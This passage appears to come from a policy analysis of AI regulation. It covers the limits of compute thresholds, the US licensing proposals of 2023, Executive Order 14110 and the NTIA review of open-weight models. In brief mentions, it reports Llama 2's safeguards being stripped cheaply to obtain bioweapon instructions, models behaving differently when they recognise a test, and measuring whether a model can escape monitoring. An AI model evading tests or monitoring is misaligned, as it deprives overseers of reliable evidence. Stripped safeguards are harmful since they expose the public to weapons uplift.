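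| 1 | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2 | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

At the central rate, the government would have to cut its compute threshold by a factor of ten about every 15 months to keep covering the same ability. After three years, a developer could produce that ability with less compute than Meta used for the first LLaMA.

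I would not trust that last figure much.

The estimate is rough because the yearly improvement ranged from none to fiftyfold across the three families, and Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the high Llama 3.1 result. They also assumed that better methods help small and large training runs equally. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small runs and much more in large ones, so the gains may shrink as runs get smaller.

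Actual models show the same trend, though. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 each took one to two times the compute of Falcon 180B. The Chinese models came out a little over two years later and were far more capable, but a compute threshold would have treated all four alike.

Hooker's own examples are less clear-cut. In one, Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024, easily outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth as many parameters. But Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took around a fifth of the compute used for Falcon. That is still a large reduction in seven months, but much smaller than the difference in size suggests.

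Meanwhile, training compute is growing about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. Many of them will be well behind the frontier by then. A government that keeps its threshold fixed will miss dangerous models trained with little compute and inspect models trained with a lot of it that are not dangerous, and moving the threshold in either direction makes one of those problems worse.

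### Computing that the threshold leaves out

Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning adds around 1% to the original training compute in most cases, and 14% in the largest case they knew of among big models. Yet fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP were fine-tuned with another 1% and achieved a fivefold gain, it would perform like a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, though its total compute would barely change.

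Heim and Koessler would leave this later work out of the count. They argue that it adds little to the total and that re-measuring a model every time someone fine-tunes it is impractical. By contrast, a recital of the EU's AI Act says that the count should include fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Neither approach works well for open weights, because thousands of other people may improve a model after its developer has finished counting.

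Distillation is a bigger gap. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's analysis, describes a developer who trains a large "teacher" model and uses its output to train a smaller "student" that is nearly as capable but stays below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Counting the compute used to generate that output would not put the student over the threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B could generate a trillion tokens for about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on them would add about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The total is less than a tenth of the threshold because it excludes the 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP used to train the teacher. Fenwick notes that the EU could still designate the student on other grounds, such as its benchmark results.

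A user can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. The gains are limited, since a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the usual computing. But a threshold that counted this computing would depend on how people used a model as well as on the model itself, and someone who publishes weights cannot know how much a stranger will later spend on running them. The expense gives the public some protection, because a criminal has to pay it again for every attempt.

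### Small models with one dangerous skill

Some harmful abilities take much less compute than general ability does. Stable Diffusion's developers reported using 150,000 hours of A100 time for its first version. Even if the chips ran at top speed throughout, that comes to less than 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about a six-hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. Such image models can produce fake sexual pictures of real people, one of the few harms for which Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk.

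Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could be very risky, and they expect other laws to deal with part of the problem. A ban on making such pictures would work better than a compute threshold, since any threshold low enough to cover Stable Diffusion would also cover a huge number of harmless models. In this case, the campaign's preference for regulating uses, which IBM had proposed to the Senate in May 2023, looks sound.

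### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Hooker concluded that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." Apart from efficiency, one reason is that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so a government cannot know whether its threshold is right. Officials will get more reports than they can handle if it is too low, and the rule will have no practical effect if it is too high. Existing rules also did not specify how to count operations, so developers could manipulate the total.

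Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misunderstood what a threshold is for. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they wanted to use it only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the results would help decide which precautions the developer had to take. They also thought small differences in how compute was counted hardly mattered, because compute was growing so fast.

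If crossing the compute threshold only triggers a notification and some tests, the developer of a harmless model loses only some time and money. That is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models, but not to the complaint that it misses dangerous ones, because nobody would be required to test a model below the threshold, even before publishing its weights.

The reply also gives little support to the licensing proposals of 2023, because a licence is far more than a filter. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided the government could lift them if they proved unnecessary. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, which was sceptical of thresholds, reached a similar position. It argued that a threshold was good enough to make OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta talk to the government,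 but would probably be ineffective for rules that imposed real costs.

The institutions behind the two papers had different interests. Heim and Koessler worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose researchers had helped develop the case for frontier regulation. Hooker ran the research lab of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Cohere turned the essay into a briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*. Developers have since provided better evidence than either side had in 2024.

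### Kaplan's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. These included models that had set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported that the figure included the later stages of training and called it bad news for any international agreement that depends on monitoring compute.

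A commenter on that post thought the word "most" allowed for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If they did, the 2023 threshold would still have covered the models that most alarmed officials in 2026, but missed several others near the frontier. Four days before the disclosure, David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, had put the leading models at roughly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported. Even well-connected outsiders were evidently guessing. Heim and Koessler were right that a cloud provider could check a developer's figure, but no such check had informed the public debate.

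Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about ever smaller training runs looks well founded. Their image-recognition figures implied a fifteenfold fall over five years, but at the rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, that fall takes about 18 months. Guha and colleagues' worry about evasion also looks reasonable, since distillation lets a developer stay below the threshold without trying to. The claim that a threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> would crush open-source developers looks weaker, because so few of their models have come near it.

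### What could replace compute

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold, but at a sixfold yearly improvement, moving it from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> makes up for only about 15 months of progress. The lower threshold would still miss the three Chinese models, and one low enough to include them would also cover many models that nobody has reason to fear. Sacks objected even to 10<sup>25</sup>, which appeared in a draft federal bill from Anthropic. He said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

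Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentage of the models released each year, and an index that combines several measures of risk. An adjusting threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But a developer could not be sure before training whether a model would be regulated, since that would depend on what competitors released. The threshold would also stop covering some models with a dangerous ability once enough models had it. Another option is "effective compute", which adjusts the raw figure for better algorithms. Heim and Koessler consider it a better guide to risk but much harder to measure, and an estimate of algorithmic improvement that ranges from none to fiftyfold a year is hard to write into law.

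In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories use loss instead. They would agree on limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. However, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss covers only the first stage of training and misses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 12 points lower. A limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

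Anthropic would rather combine measures of what the finished model can do, whether it can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI does by itself. Outside evaluators would have access to the laboratories to check. These measures are closer to what regulators care about, but they are hard to make before a training run, and models can behave differently when they recognise a test.

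A law can use compute to decide which models get tested and another criterion to decide what happens next. Anthropic's draft bill did roughly this. It used 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to identify frontier models, but would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Tests based on harm have gaps as well. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the July break-in at Hugging Face fell short of the reporting threshold in its AI safety law. In November the state published recommendations for baseline standards and independent testing that would apply to all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety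 framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Covering every company would include those whose models took little compute to train, but it could put the heaviest burden on the smallest developers.

The failures of compute thresholds show that compute is a poor measure of danger, but a model that was cheap to train can still be dangerous. These failures are therefore a much better argument for testing what models can do before anyone publishes the weights than for having no rule. Compute can still help to choose which models to test, if the threshold is low, the government revises it often, and officials can add a model that falls below it. A lower threshold requires a cheaper first test, because otherwise volunteer groups will end up paying for tests designed for Anthropic and OpenAI.

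## Licensing proposals in the US Congress

In 2023 a general licence requirement for AI developers would have needed an act of Congress, whatever threshold it used. Senators of both parties were receptive when Altman suggested one on 16 May, and two of them had published a plan by September, but Congress never enacted it. Three years later the executive branch used existing export controls to take two American models offline.

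### The reception of Altman's idea

At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large corporations ever pleading to be regulated before, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Senator Graham wanted an agency that could issue licences and revoke them, and he asked each witness whether they agreed. Altman agreed, as did Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. Marcus wanted something like the approval process for drugs, in which a company would have to persuade outside scientists that a product's benefits outweighed its harms before releasing it to 100 million people.

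Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed. She wanted Congress to define the riskiest uses of AI and make companies assess and disclose how their systems performed in those uses. She said existing agencies could start immediately, and she did not want to delay action on present harms. Senator Chris Coons objected that those agencies lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Senator Hirono pointed out that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes AI hard to regulate by use.

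Montgomery softened her position under questioning, telling Graham that some AI tools might need a licence and Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a specialised agency. But in a later opinion piece for The Hill, Montgomery (2023) again urged Congress to use existing agencies and "not create something new from scratch."

Even senators who liked the idea of licensing had practical objections. Hirono could not picture a scheme that would cover such a vast technology. Hawley said that companies usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. When Marcus objected that lawsuits would be too slow, Hawley asked whether they would be slower than Congress. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles" around an agency without enough scientists, and that rules can help big companies get bigger.

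No open-source developer testified. Altman spoke up for them, warning against a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. Marcus warned of rules that would do little except keep small companies out. Supporters of licensing had made two of the campaign's main arguments two months before Llama 2 was released and five months before Mozilla's statement.

Altman also told Booker that one benefit of having only a few companies at the frontier was that the government would have fewer to watch. A licence would therefore be easier to enforce in the kind of concentrated industry that the campaign feared.

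### Hawley's principles and the September framework

Senator Josh Hawley proposed an AI licence on 7 June 2023, three weeks after he complained about agencies being captured by the industries they regulate and a day after he and Blumenthal wrote to Meta about LLaMA. His office's *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023) still listed the right to sue first. The other principles were protection for personal data, age limits, a block on AI technology moving to and from China, and a licence for anyone working on generative AI models.

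Hawley set no threshold for the licence. Read literally, his principle would have covered a student fine-tuning a small model as well as OpenAI. He also did not specify who would issue the licences or on what conditions.

The framework that Hawley and Blumenthal published in early September was more developed, though only about a page long. AGORA, Georgetown University's archive of AI laws and proposals, holds a copy as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). The framework would have required licences for companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. This combined Altman's concern with powerful models and IBM's concern with dangerous uses.

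An independent oversight body would have run the scheme. To get a licence, a developer would have had to:

- register information about its models;
- maintain a risk-management programme;
- test models before deployment;
- control the quality and handling of its data;
- report harmful incidents.

The oversight body could have audited applicants and shared enforcement with state attorneys general. Its staff would have had to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, which addressed Hawley's complaint about regulatory capture. The framework also called for a public database of models and incidents, and for monitoring of AI's effects on jobs.

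The senators were vague about the most important boundary, which models would need a license. They gave no compute threshold and did not define "sophisticated". By naming GPT-4, they set a lower bar for licensing than Altman, who had told Hirono that he did not want licensing for the models then available. They also used "register" and "license" almost interchangeably and never said when the body could refuse an application. The conditions and audits imply that it could, but a weak version of the law might have required only registration and inspections.

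The framework does not mention open-weight models. None of its listed conditions would clearly have prevented their release, because a developer can test a model, document its data and report known incidents before or after publishing the weights. In this respect the framework was less of an obstacle to open release than Microsoft's blueprint.

The senators also wanted export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. This part of the framework could have caused open developers more trouble, because a company that hosts its model can refuse Chinese customers, but anyone in China can download published weights. If Congress had applied the restriction to weights, a developer with a licence might still have been unable to publish its model.

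Other provisions were close to what critics of Big Tech wanted. Developers would have had to disclose essential information about their training data and give independent researchers access to the data needed to evaluate models. People harmed by AI would have been able to sue. Meta would have had more reason to dislike these provisions than EleutherAI, which published its training data.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, responded sympathetically but noted that the government would need to define the harms that licensed companies had to prevent. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington. The two senators did not introduce a licensing bill that year. When their subcommittee met on 12 September, they were promoting a narrower bill that would have denied AI companies immunity under Section 230,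 the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript US Senate Judiciary Hearing on Oversight of A.I*.

### What the open-source side asked for

Stability AI (2023) wrote to Blumenthal and Hawley three days before Altman testified. The company argued that open models let outsiders check for flaws, help small companies compete, and allow banks and hospitals to use AI without sending private data to a supplier. It warned that "overbroad rules" could eliminate open innovation, but also suggested several rules.

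Stability AI suggested that the government consider policies to encourage cloud companies to report unusually large training runs. Kapoor and Narayanan soon attacked this kind of monitoring as a step towards surveillance. Stability AI also suggested security guidelines for developers of highly capable models that met set criteria for serious risk. This is hard to reconcile with publishing such models, since there is no need to secure weights that anyone can download. Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, did not oppose all restraint, having signed the open letter in March that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

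The submission lists "licensing" among the measures that policymakers should consider before they regulate, but the word probably means terms of use like those attached to Stable Diffusion. The submission does not discuss a government licence. In August, after Altman's proposal had become well known, the company's head of public policy was still arguing in general terms. His *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks* (Brooks, 2023) recommended a "measured response" and asked Congress to promote open innovation.

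Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, testified to the House Science Committee on 22 June. He compared AI to software, which governments regulate in particular applications, such as medical devices, rather than in general. He argued that restricting open science would slow the United States more than China. He also said that openness enabled universities, charities and governments to counterbalance large private companies.

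In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, Delangue (2023) asked for detailed documentation of models and datasets, more funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a national research resource to give academics and small companies access to computing. He did not mention a licence, but he acknowledged that a fully open system can attract malicious users and described how Hugging Face let researchers limit access to sensitive models.

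Other witnesses at the House hearing dealt with licensing more directly. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics researcher at Harvard, said that an onerous licence would stop students from experimenting, and suggested that whether a product needed one might depend on how many people used it. Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, wanted companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and wanted the largest models tested before publication.

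Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat and a representative from Silicon Valley, preferred registration to licensing. She said Congress often did not know enough to design a licence, and found the task "very daunting" when even developers did not fully understand their models. Registration would let outsiders audit the models without making the government decide in advance which ones were safe.

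Mozilla made the clearest objection to licensing in November, at one of the AI Insight Forums that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was holding with three colleagues. Surman told the senators that a "restrictive licensing regime" would make a few dominant companies the gatekeepers of AI. He asked instead for incentives for openness, a federal privacy law, public funding for technologies that protect privacy, and liability shared among everyone who contributes to an AI product.

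Surman wanted binding rules to distinguish a small non-profit from a technology giant that releases open models as part of its business strategy, but he did not ask for open-source developers to be exempt. He was also sceptical of regulating only the final uses of AI, because some problems, such as bias, begin in the original model and its developer is best placed to fix them. This put him at odds with Montgomery and Delangue, so the campaign had no agreed alternative to licensing.

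### Harris, Zuckerberg and Llama 2

The best-known argument about open models in Congress took place on 13 September at the first of Schumer's closed-door Insight Forums. According to press reports, Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said that his organisation had stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours' work, and that the model had then given instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such information on the internet.

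Harris and Zuckerberg were making different points, and both had some merit. Harris was right that people could cheaply remove Llama 2's safeguards, so Meta's safety training could not justify the release. But his demonstration did not show that the instructions would work, or that they would help someone more than a search engine would. Zuckerberg's reply was a one-sentence version of the marginal-risk argument, which the RAND and OpenAI studies later supported.

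But like Manning's defence of the first LLaMA, the reply covered only one model, and someone would have to check it again for each stronger successor. Matheny's June proposal would have required that check before release, but would not necessarily have stopped Meta from publishing the model.

### Why no licence became law

In May 2024 Schumer and his colleagues published a roadmap based on the forums. It recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and did not propose a general licence for developers. It left committees to investigate how closed and open release differ. The 118th Congress, which had heard Altman's testimony, ended in January 2025 without passing a licensing law.

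The campaign got the result it wanted on licensing, but its other requests did no better than the licence:

| Request in 2023 | Who made it | Result in Congress by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictive licence | Surman | No licensing law |
| Federal privacy law | Surman | Not passed |
| National computing resource for research | Stability AI, Delangue | No permanent programme in law; a pilot began under Biden's executive order |
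| Reports by cloud companies on large training runs | Stability AI | No law |
| General rules for high-risk uses | Montgomery | No law |

The campaign's own proposals also failed to advance in Congress, which suggests that inertia mattered more than the campaign's influence. Republicans controlled the House and Democrats narrowly controlled the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes. The House also spent three weeks of October 2023 without a speaker. At the May hearing, Coons had pointed out that Congress had failed to regulate data privacy even though companies were asking it to.

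Members of Congress who agreed that AI should be regulated disagreed about how to do it. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) reported "bipartisan unanimity" about regulating AI at the subcommittee's July hearing, but Hawley wanted lawsuits, Graham wanted an agency, and Lofgren was wary of licensing altogether. Senator Kennedy had also raised doubts about Congress itself in May, when he asked witnesses to assume that many of its members did not understand AI and might regulate it enthusiastically anyway.

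Industry lobbying is an incomplete explanation, because OpenAI and Microsoft, two of the most influential AI companies, lobbied for licences in 2023. IBM and Meta opposed them, and their commercial lobbying is hard to separate from the open-source campaign they helped to lead. Companies probably had more effect later, when Altman stopped asking for government approval before release and licensing lost its most prominent supporter in the industry.

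Competition with China was also used to argue both for and against tighter regulation. Altman warned that a badly run agency could slow American companies and let China get ahead, and Delangue made a similar argument for open science. Hawley and Blumenthal treated competition with China as a reason to restrict the movement of advanced models. Dewey Murdick, who ran CSET, told the House Science Committee that fear of China should not deter oversight, partly because China's leaders were wary of language models they could not control.

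The campaign probably made licensing less attractive by showing that startups, universities and charities, as well as large companies, objected to it. But it never had to defeat a licensing bill in a vote, and several legislators already had similar doubts. Even without the campaign, Congress probably would not have passed a licensing law in 2023.

### The senators try again

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have to take part and supply information about their models before deploying them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to draft a plan for permanent federal oversight.

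The bill is narrower than the 2023 framework. A developer would have to participate in the programme to release its model lawfully, but would not generally need a passing grade. The programme therefore resembles a compulsory inspection more than a licence.

The sponsors also replaced the vague word "sophisticated" with a number that is now outdated. Given Kaplan's disclosure, the bill would exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 models and most open-weight models. It would therefore affect the campaign's members much less than the 2023 framework might have.

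### Export controls as a licence

The bill had not become law when the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. Exporters of controlled goods and technology generally need the department's permission, so officials could already use a form of licensing. The government lifted the controls on Mythos on 26 June and on Fable on 30 June.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, a Fortune column, argued that the United States was in effect running a licensing regime while denying it. He called the regime almost completely ad hoc, with opaque rules that officials were apparently making up as they went. This fairly describes the effect, though the government had not created a general duty to apply for permission before releasing a model.

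The 2023 framework would at least have given developers a list of conditions, a known regulator and staff bound by conflict-of-interest rules. Anthropic had none of these protections. Officials had considerable power over frontier models, but because Congress had not passed a licensing law, they had no procedure designed for using it.

The controls also restricted a closed developer, Anthropic, although the campaign had expected licensing to protect such companies from open competitors. Officials could withdraw Mythos and Fable only because Anthropic had not published the models' weights.

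Kahn reported that the episode made customers, especially in Europe, more reluctant to depend on American frontier models, and that more American businesses were discussing open models. A licence-like restriction had therefore made open weights more attractive in the short term. But the best open models were Chinese, and the US government might restrict them next.

By early July the government was reportedly working with leading laboratories on voluntary cybersecurity standards. A developer that met them could reasonably expect the government not to object to a release. Anthropic was also helping officials develop a way to rate the severity of failures in a model's safeguards. According to Kahn, its initial partners included Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but not OpenAI. Clearer standards would fix part of the problem Kahn described, but they would also give the largest companies an early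 say in rules that smaller developers might later have to follow. Marcus had warned the Senate of a similar risk in 2023.

After the November 2026 elections, Congress still had proposals that would put such powers into law. Unless both houses pass the 2025 bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Anthropic's draft federal bill is closer to true licensing because it would let the government block a release.

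## The 2023 executive order's reporting rule and its critics

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to report to the government. It did not require anyone to get permission to train or publish a model, and Congress never voted on a licence. Many opponents of licensing still attacked the order, partly over its terms and partly over what they thought it would lead to.

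### What the order required

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in the Federal Register, targeted "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example was a model that made it substantially easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. Models that met the definition were covered even if they had safeguards.

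Companies developing such models, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- their training plans, and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done to make it safer.

The order told the Commerce Secretary to work out which models and computing clusters these duties should cover, and set thresholds to apply in the meantime. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if it had trained the model mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster had to report its location and computing power if it could theoretically perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, which would take about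 320,000 of the A100 chips that Meta used for LLaMA. A cluster of that size running at top speed would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under 12 days.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. An A100 needs about 89,000 hours at top speed to perform 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and real training is perhaps half as fast. At Amazon's 2023 rental prices, the computing would have cost roughly $250,000 to $750,000, which a startup or a well-funded university laboratory could afford. Reaching the general threshold would have cost closer to $100 million.

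The order required "companies" to report models, but required companies, individuals and other organisations to report computing clusters. Read literally, the model reporting rule might not have applied to a university or a volunteer group.

The order drew its authority from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president, among other things, demand information from industry. Although well suited to that purpose, the law is a poor legal basis for running a licensing system. The reporting section gave officials no power to reject a model or delay its release.

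A separate provision used emergency powers over foreign hacking to tell the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. Stability AI had made a similar suggestion to the Senate in May, without limiting it to foreign customers.

### The letter from Andreessen Horowitz

Andreessen Horowitz, which had backed Meta's statement in July, organised a letter to Biden within days. According to the Press Herald, the signatories included Amjad Masad of the coding startup Replit, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify. Yann LeCun and the programmer John Carmack signed too. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Replit and would lead an investment in Mistral that December.

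In *Open Source AI*, McNamara (2023), an engineer who supported the letter, says its main complaint was that the order defined its terms too broadly. The signatories also argued that open models were easier to check for bias and security flaws, and asked the administration to keep talking to them.

One of the letter's arguments was false. People worry about AI models partly because nobody can fully explain how they reach their answers, and the letter claimed that recent advances had "resolved this issue". Carmack and Martin Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who promoted the letter, both later admitted that the claim was wrong, and Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter.

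Casado also told reporters that having to report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. That is hard to believe for the largest language models, because a company that has spent $100 million on computing can afford to write up its security measures and test results, most of which it should have on file anyway.

The complaint about definitions was better, but it confused the definition of a dual-use model with the rule about who had to report. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made the same mistake in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (2023). He argued that every existing model already met the definition, because even weak models, like the internet, could do the dangerous things it listed. But if the internet already offers the same help, a model does not substantially lower the barrier to building a weapon,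 so the definition's first example does not apply. In any case, the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, was trained with less than a hundredth of the computing power set as the general reporting threshold.

### What the text supported

Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani were much calmer about the order in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, even though two of them had written the case against licensing that Mozilla quoted. They sorted the policies that might affect openness into six groups and found that the order drew on all but licensing and liability, the group they considered most hostile to open release. They noted that every open model then available was well below the threshold, and judged the order good news on balance.

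Narayanan and colleagues criticised the order for requiring so little transparency. Developers had to tell the government about their safety tests, but they did not have to tell the public about training data, the workers who labelled it or how people used the models. Narayanan and colleagues also pointed out that someone who fine-tuned an open model would not have to report the result, even if it behaved very differently from the original. They welcomed a pilot programme to give academics computing power, which Stability AI and Hugging Face had asked Congress for.

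The order did not ban open models. Bindu Reddy, who ran the startup Abacus.AI, said it essentially banned fully open models with more than 10 billion parameters, because developers had to report how they protected the weights. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wanted stricter rules, replied in *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023) that a developer could comply by writing that it had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. He was right about the text. The reporting rule was plainly written on the assumption that weights were secret, but the order did not require them to be.

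Katie Link of Hugging Face liked the order's stronger checks on buyers of synthetic DNA but worried about its effect on biological research and open science. She argued that the hardest part of making a biological weapon is the laboratory work, not finding the information. Her concern had some basis in the text, which set a low reporting threshold for biological models. In 2024 the startup EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a protein model, with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, ten times that threshold. But even for such models, the order required a report and did not stop anyone from publishing.

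### What the critics feared would follow

In a response that Mowshowitz quotes, Andrew Ng wrote that the order "isn't currently stifling startups and open source" but seemed to be a step in that direction. He argued that small companies would eventually cross a fixed threshold as computing got cheaper, and that governments tend to make reporting requirements more burdensome over time. He wanted rules for applications of AI instead. Jim Fan of Nvidia agreed, and pointed out that somebody could mount a gun on a robot dog and guide it with an image-recognition model too small for any compute threshold to cover.

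The order's text gave these fears some support. The Commerce Secretary could change the technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis" without going to Congress, so the department could have lowered the threshold until it covered open models. The order also directed officials to consider regulatory options for models with widely available weights, so restrictions were at least under consideration.

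Some of the order's supporters also made fears of further restrictions look reasonable. Mowshowitz mocked critics for panicking about paperwork, but he also wrote that he hoped the reports would lead to real restrictions and that he would favour a ban on publishing sufficiently dangerous models. Narayanan and colleagues accepted that a registry could lead to licensing. Critics could therefore fairly worry that such restrictions would follow, as long as they did not claim that the order already contained them.

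Other critics, including Andreessen Horowitz co-founder Ben Horowitz, did make that claim. Horowitz called parts of the order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", including its approach to open source, according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). But the order's main action on open weights was to start a public consultation, which his firm was free to answer. The order also told agencies to stop dominant companies from using chips, cloud services and data to disadvantage competitors, which a large company trying to write its own rules would be unlikely to have asked for.

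### The consultation on open weights

The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president on models with widely available weights. The work went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises the president on communications policy. NTIA's request for comments, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models Widely Available*, acknowledged that neither "open" nor "widely available" had an agreed meaning and described openness as a matter of degree.

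The best-known reply was the March 2024 letter led by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Nearly 50 people and organisations signed, including computer scientists, housing-discrimination campaigners and free-market groups. Their argument had four parts, as Mozilla summarised it:

- Open models have large benefits for innovation, competition, research, civil rights and security.
- The department should judge open models by their marginal risk compared with closed ones, and there was little evidence of any.
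- Where openness does make a risk worse, rules on how people use AI are more likely to work than limits on sharing models.
- The government should actively promote openness, and should not leave the policy to national security agencies.

The signatories wanted agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science to have a say on the last point, according to the letter's text in the R Street Institute's *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*.

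NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then the most capable open-weight model. It advised against restricting open weights for now, because there was too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that officials collect evidence, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and act if the risks grew. NTIA also wanted the government to do its own research and hire more experts, and it hoped to learn from the Department of Energy's plan to study these models on the department's supercomputers.

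The campaign got much of what it wanted. NTIA accepted that open models had real benefits and should be compared with closed models and existing technology. The letter had cited the shortage of evidence mainly as a reason to leave models alone and regulate their uses, but NTIA saw it as a reason to keep monitoring, and kept the option of restricting access to a model's weights if the evidence changed.

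NTIA's position was the stronger of the two. Rules on use cannot do much about a criminal running a downloaded model in private, so the third part of the letter was its weakest. But NTIA's plan needed an agency with the money and staff to do the monitoring, and it depended on an order that the next president could cancel.

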